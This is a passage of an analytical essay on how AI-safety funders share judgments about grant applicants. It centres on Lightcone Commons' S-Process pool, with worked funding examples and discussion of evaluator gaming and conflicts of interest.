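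Linch was sad that the LTFF usually couldn't give applicants detailed feedback, but thought this was probably the right decision. He once wrote fairly detailed feedback for an applicant but was persuaded not to send it, and afterwards thought the reasons were probably good. He would have liked to give more feedback if the fund had about three times the staff, but in 2023 he thought that faster decisions and having more people look at each application should come first.

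The effort of sharing reasons is part of the problem, even when a funder has already written them down. Catherine Low, who works on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism, has said that such notes often need a lot of work before an applicant can see them. A note like "seems weak, ask J." may be enough for a colleague but would only upset the applicant.

A funder could instead tick one of a few boxes: no money, out of scope, not fully assessed, or judged on the merits. In seconds, it could tell the next funder what that funder most needs to know. This would not help much with misconduct. If the funder ticked "judged on the merits" for someone it suspected of fraud, it would mislead the next funder, and if it left the boxes blank only in such cases, everyone would soon know what a blank form meant. Applicants can also quote only the favorable parts of a letter, so the next funder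 should ask for permission to see the original. It could limit these requests to applicants it wants to fund.

### Open discussion of applications

Chen suggested a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read. He thought he would be happy to share Manifund's thoughts with the applicant and everyone else 97% of the time. This fits Manifund's general approach, which one of its leaders described as keeping almost nothing private in an ideal world, apart from things like bomb-making instructions.

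An open channel would let applicants see and answer what funders say about them. It suits Manifund, where proposals are already public, better than funds that promise privacy, because even a neutral question about someone reveals that they have applied. At the LTFF's volume of 878 applications a year, the remaining 3% would be about 26 people, probably including most of those with serious character problems, so funders would still need a private way to discuss them.

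Impact markets go further by making the evaluation public. Dawn Drescher wrote in the same comments that an applicant could post one standard proposal on AI Safety Impact Markets instead of writing a new one for each funder. Anyone could criticise it, and the platform would score supporters on how the projects they backed turned out. Drescher said that most of the people she had talked to didn't mind the risk of public criticism, because they wanted feedback and rarely got any from funders. But people willing to talk to the founder of such a platform may mind less than most.

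Drescher thought public information could also correct rumours. In her example, people say an applicant is a drug addict. A former flatmate makes a small donation and explains that the applicant only takes tiny doses of LSD. If the project later does well, the flatmate's score improves. The correction might work, but it would put the applicant's drug use on the internet permanently and reward a friend for vouching for them.

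She was more concerned about plagiarism, dishonesty and harm to other people, which scores based on a project's results might not reflect. She was considering a section where users could report such things anonymously. Unlike with a private channel, the accused could see the accusations, but so could any future employer, and the accused would have no named accuser to question.

A newer platform, grantmaking.ai, has adopted part of this approach. Its applications are mostly public, though applicants can keep some sensitive details private. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, community members can endorse or criticise projects, which shows funders which ones have broad support and which are controversial. This should work well for a research plan, which outsiders can read and debate. But if Wilhelmina never paid a former assistant, the assistant is unlikely to say so there while still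 hoping to work in the field.

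## Does reviewing one shared pool of applications solve the problem?

A shared pool solves the part of the problem that comes from funders reading applications one after another. It can't undo selection that happened before an application reached the pool, and a single evaluator's mistake can still get a project funded. The newest test is Lightcone Commons, which ran its first round in the second half of 2026. It uses the S-Process, the method of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

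### What changes when funders read at the same time

In the worked example of 1,000 projects, the share of good projects among the small fund's approvals rises from 30% to 63% if the fund reviews every application alongside the foundation, instead of only those the foundation refused. But the added approvals are all projects the foundation would have funded anyway, so the two funders together still support the same 540 projects.

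Most of the benefit comes from comparing opinions. Both funders like 220 of the projects, and 192 of those (87%) are good. If there were money for only 220 grants, these would be by far the best choice. One funder picking 220 at random from the projects it liked would support about 139 good ones. The fund also no longer has to find out whether the foundation disliked a project, because it can read the foundation's opinion and ask about it before paying.

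A shared pool may also stop funders from waiting for one another to give. Lightcone Commons argues that donors want to give last, unlike investors, who want to be the first to invest in a good company. Splitting the cost of a grant removes much of the reason to wait, at least among the funders who take part.

### How the S-Process works

The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says that in its version, each evaluator specifies how valuable further money would be to each applicant. For example, the first $50,000, which lets a researcher start work, might do far more good than the next $50,000. An algorithm then lets the evaluators take turns recommending money for whatever they value most. Donors can simulate many ways of dividing their money among the evaluators.

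Lightcone Commons opens a similar process to more funders. It invites individuals, charities and companies from almost any country to apply (Habryka, 2026). The form's four required parts cover the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics. Staff read each application first and add subject tags, ratings from one to five stars and a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. Evaluators can also recommend projects that never applied.

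Each evaluator then submits a "funding order". They fund their favourite project until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for the next one, then fund both, and so on down the list. Funders also submit an order, but theirs can include evaluators as well as projects. When two people want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one wants to give more than the other, that person pays the extra alone.

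Funders can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit money. If one of them changes an allocation at the end, the others may respond, and the round closes only when every funder approves their own result. They then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

### Two funders, two evaluators and three projects

Suppose Gunnar has $300,000 to give and Odile has $100,000. Gunnar wants Marit, an evaluator, to direct $225,000, and then wants a second evaluator, Desmond, to direct up to $100,000. Odile trusts only Desmond.

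Gunnar and Odile split Desmond's first $100,000 three to one, in proportion to their budgets, so Gunnar gives him $75,000 and Odile gives him $25,000. Odile's remaining $75,000 also goes to Desmond. Marit now directs $225,000 and Desmond directs $175,000.

Both evaluators' first choice is a laboratory that tests AI models for deception. Marit would give it up to $160,000 and Desmond up to $190,000. Marit pays $90,000 of the first $160,000 and Desmond pays $70,000, then Desmond adds the last $30,000. Marit spends the rest of her money on a policy newsletter, and Desmond spends his on a summer school.

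| Project | Through Marit | Through Desmond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $90,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| Newsletter | $135,000 | $0 | $135,000 |
| Summer school | $0 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| All projects | $225,000 | $175,000 | $400,000 |

If Gunnar or Odile changed their mind about an evaluator, the algorithm could recalculate everything at once, whereas separate funders would have to renegotiate each shared grant.

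### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15m to $25m. His tentative list of funders in July 2026 added up to about $24.3m.

| Funder | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5m |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3m and $2m |
| LTFF | About $2m |
| ARM Fund | About $2m |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
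| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

By 1 November, Manifund's bulletin gave an expected total of about $45m. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on the round. To show that the pool improved selection, someone would need to know not only who received grants, but also which applicants other funders had already refused and how their projects turned out.

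Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluators and 3% to the platform, Lightcone Commons. Large funders get discounts. Without a discount, $20m in grants would earn the evaluators $400,000 and Lightcone Commons $600,000. Evaluators earn the same whether a grant succeeds or fails, so their incentive to choose well comes mainly from wanting funders to return.

The confidentiality rules give applicants limited protection. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor (someone with a budget for fast grants) can see an application by default. Any of them may show it to outside referees or say publicly that the person applied. Applicants with very sensitive information can leave it out and ask evaluators to contact them for it.

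Evaluators have more control over their own write-ups, which they can keep private, show to chosen people or open to everyone on the platform except applicants. An applicant may therefore never see a damaging comment that every funder in the round has read.

### Dropping the speculation grant

The SFF uses its speculation grants, which selected people can award quickly from their own budgets, partly as an entry test. An applicant normally needs one to compete on equal terms in the main round. A commenter on Habryka's announcement pointed out that the SFF's evaluators can now "whitelist" an application that didn't get a speculation grant if they evaluate it themselves. Habryka welcomed the exception but still wouldn't tell an applicant that the grant was optional.

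The value of such a test depends on how many people read each application. In the worked example, if three independent grantors read all 1,000 projects and one favourable opinion is enough, 640 projects pass. The test rejects 358 poor projects and only two good ones. If one grantor reads each project, 380 pass, and the test rejects 60 good ones. It is unclear how many grantors read a typical SFF application.

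Speculation grantors are sometimes more generous than the evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $0.59m in speculation grants beyond what the evaluators later recommended. That is small compared with the $34m the SFF gave in 2025, but it doesn't measure how many good projects the test kept out.

Even with the test, the SFF had trouble keeping up in 2026. It had six evaluators on its main track and three on each of its two specialised tracks, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). Another evaluator, Mowshowitz, reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that more than 200 applications remained after the filter and that the process "was clearly breaking down". The SFF expected each evaluator to work about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz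 spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time.

Lightcone Commons plans to drop the test, which should help an unknown applicant who would have failed to interest a speculation grantor. But it also lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, and if they use the star ratings to decide what to open, a low staff rating could have the same effect as failing the test. One commenter asked Habryka whether staff would steer the money in this way.

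A shared pool also makes a project's failure to get money harder to interpret. Mowshowitz planned to leave projects outside his main interests off his list. If a project ends a round without a grant, seven evaluators may have read it and been unimpressed, or none may have read it. A funder outside the pool would need to find out which before counting the result as a refusal.

### Refusals from outside the pool

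Coefficient Giving was not on the July list of funders, although Moskovitz was. If Coefficient Giving has already funded the best projects of some kind and refused the others, every evaluator in the shared pool chooses from the same weaker group. Several careful evaluators can sort that group better than one can, but it will still lack the good projects that were already funded.

The four required parts of the application include no explicit question about earlier refusals. Adding one would be easy, and all the funders would receive each applicant's answer at the same time.

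Lightcone Commons reduces the problem by collecting applications from many places. It has imported recent, live applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some projects reach the pool before the first funder has decided. Applicants to a fund sponsored by the non-profit Ought also enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

Slow decisions could make the pool worse, because the strongest applicants may accept money or jobs elsewhere. A commenter estimated that applicants might wait two to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that the wait should average about two months after the first round. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks.

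Each later round will also contain some projects that were passed over in the previous one. Evaluators will be able to read any earlier comments about those applicants that the commenters made widely visible. This is a better record of refusals than most small funders have had, though it covers only refusals inside the pool.

### One enthusiastic evaluator

No evaluator or funder can block another's grant. Lightcone Commons can decline to process a payment through its own charity or company, but the funder can still pay directly. The unilateralist's curse therefore also applies inside the pool. If seven evaluators each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one would recommend it would be 52%.

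A warning can still reduce the grant. Suppose Marit believes that the organiser of the summer school mistreats students, and says so. Gunnar moves his $75,000 from Desmond to Marit. Desmond now has only Odile's $100,000. He spends $70,000 of it on the laboratory, so the summer school gets $30,000 instead of $75,000. That might still be enough to run the course.

Direct grants leave less time for warnings. A funder can let a chosen grantor pay out money immediately, without review, though it can also require a checklist or approve each grant itself. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from the round refills the grantor's budget. A grantor who backs projects that nobody else likes will gradually run out of money. This discourages careless grants, but the round's decision comes only after the grantee has received the money.

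### Evaluators who read one another's views

Habryka wants evaluators to debate in documents and recorded conversations. They don't have to take part, but he expects funders to entrust less money to those who don't. The debates could expose a weak plan or bring out private knowledge about an applicant. They could also lead everyone to repeat a mistake made by the first person to give an opinion.

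In the worked example, a project that two independent evaluators like has an 87% chance of being good. If the second merely adopts the first's opinion, the chance is 63%, the same as with one evaluator. A funder who sees two names beside a project can't tell these cases apart unless both evaluators formed a view before they talked. Evaluators could keep their first assessments private until everyone has finished. The platform's settings seem to allow this, but Habryka's rules don't require it.

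Mowshowitz is more concerned about what would happen without something like the S-Process. He expects that new donors would give a lot of money to bureaucratic regranting organisations that worry about "negative selection" and make correlated mistakes. He may be right, but he was encouraging donors to join a platform that pays him a share of what he directs. The pool also reduces correlated mistakes only if its evaluators really differ.

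### Gaming the process

Funders and evaluators can game how the process splits costs. If Desmond knows that Marit will pay for the laboratory, he can leave it off his list and spend all $175,000 on the summer school. Marit then pays the laboratory's $160,000 alone and has only $65,000 left for the newsletter. By hiding his support for the laboratory, Desmond moves an extra $100,000 to the summer school, his second choice.

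Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, thinks people can't game the system without being obvious about it. He says the SFF is unusually good at shutting out those who try, and that Lightcone Commons will have to do the same. By default, all funders and evaluators on Lightcone Commons can see one another's funding orders, so someone might well notice that Desmond had praised the laboratory and then left it out. The omission would be harder to notice if he had never written about the laboratory, since evaluators may skip any application.

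Applicants can mislead evaluators too. Habryka wrote that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. A commenter on his announcement claimed to have seen people with "personality disturbances" apply successfully for grants, and recommended that grantmakers read a book on manipulative people. The commenter gave no examples, so the comment doesn't show how common this is.

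In a shared pool, one polished proposal reaches every funder, and convincing one evaluator may be enough to get funded. But an evaluator who knows the applicant's history can warn all the others in one comment. The Pangram score helps less, because honest researchers may use AI to write their applications and dishonest ones may not.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether it would count as gaming to study, before applying, the projects that usually win grants. Learning how to explain a budget seems harmless, but copying earlier winners' fashionable words would make it harder for evaluators to tell good projects from bad ones, and might hide what was unusual about a good one.

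### Conflicts of interest

The people who run, judge and receive grants in this field often know one another, sometimes by design. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of Lightcone's earlier programme, says the programme chose about five evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and referees. An evaluator who has worked with an applicant may know things that a proposal would not reveal, which helps against adverse selection, but may also find it hard to rank a friend's project last.

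Habryka had confirmed seven evaluators by July. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, and a third, Yafah Edelman, works at Epoch AI. Caleb Parikh runs both the LTFF and the ARM Fund, which together planned to contribute about $4m. Habryka runs the platform, is one of its evaluators and personally selects every evaluator whom a funder doesn't bring along. He also leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which depends on donations.

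Mowshowitz also raises money for an organisation he advises. In December 2026, he published an appeal for $650,000 by Balsa Research, a policy non-profit, in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and promised his views on Lightcone Commons in the same post. Balsa mainly works on American shipping law, and an appeal to readers is not an application to the pool. But funders who follow his recommendations should know about the connection, which is at least easy to find because he published the appeal under his own name.

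Habryka's announcement has no rule on conflicts of interest. It also allows pseudonymous evaluators, whose connections funders would struggle to check, though he expects new funders to trust them with less money. Evaluators could disclose any job, close friendship or payment that links them to a project on their list, and leave the ranking of their own organisations to others.

Some people want an institution outside the pool to handle complaints. On 23 November, Young wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026) that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting" like 2022, and asked what Lightcone Commons could do or fund to make it go better. He wanted a way to report problems but didn't know how to keep it from discouraging people. Austin Chen of Manifund proposed an "AI safety court" that would judge allegations for events, admissions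 processes and other community spaces. Funders could presumably use its findings too. Unlike a private note between evaluators, a court could give an accused applicant a hearing, but it would have its own conflicts of interest if it relied on the same few donors.
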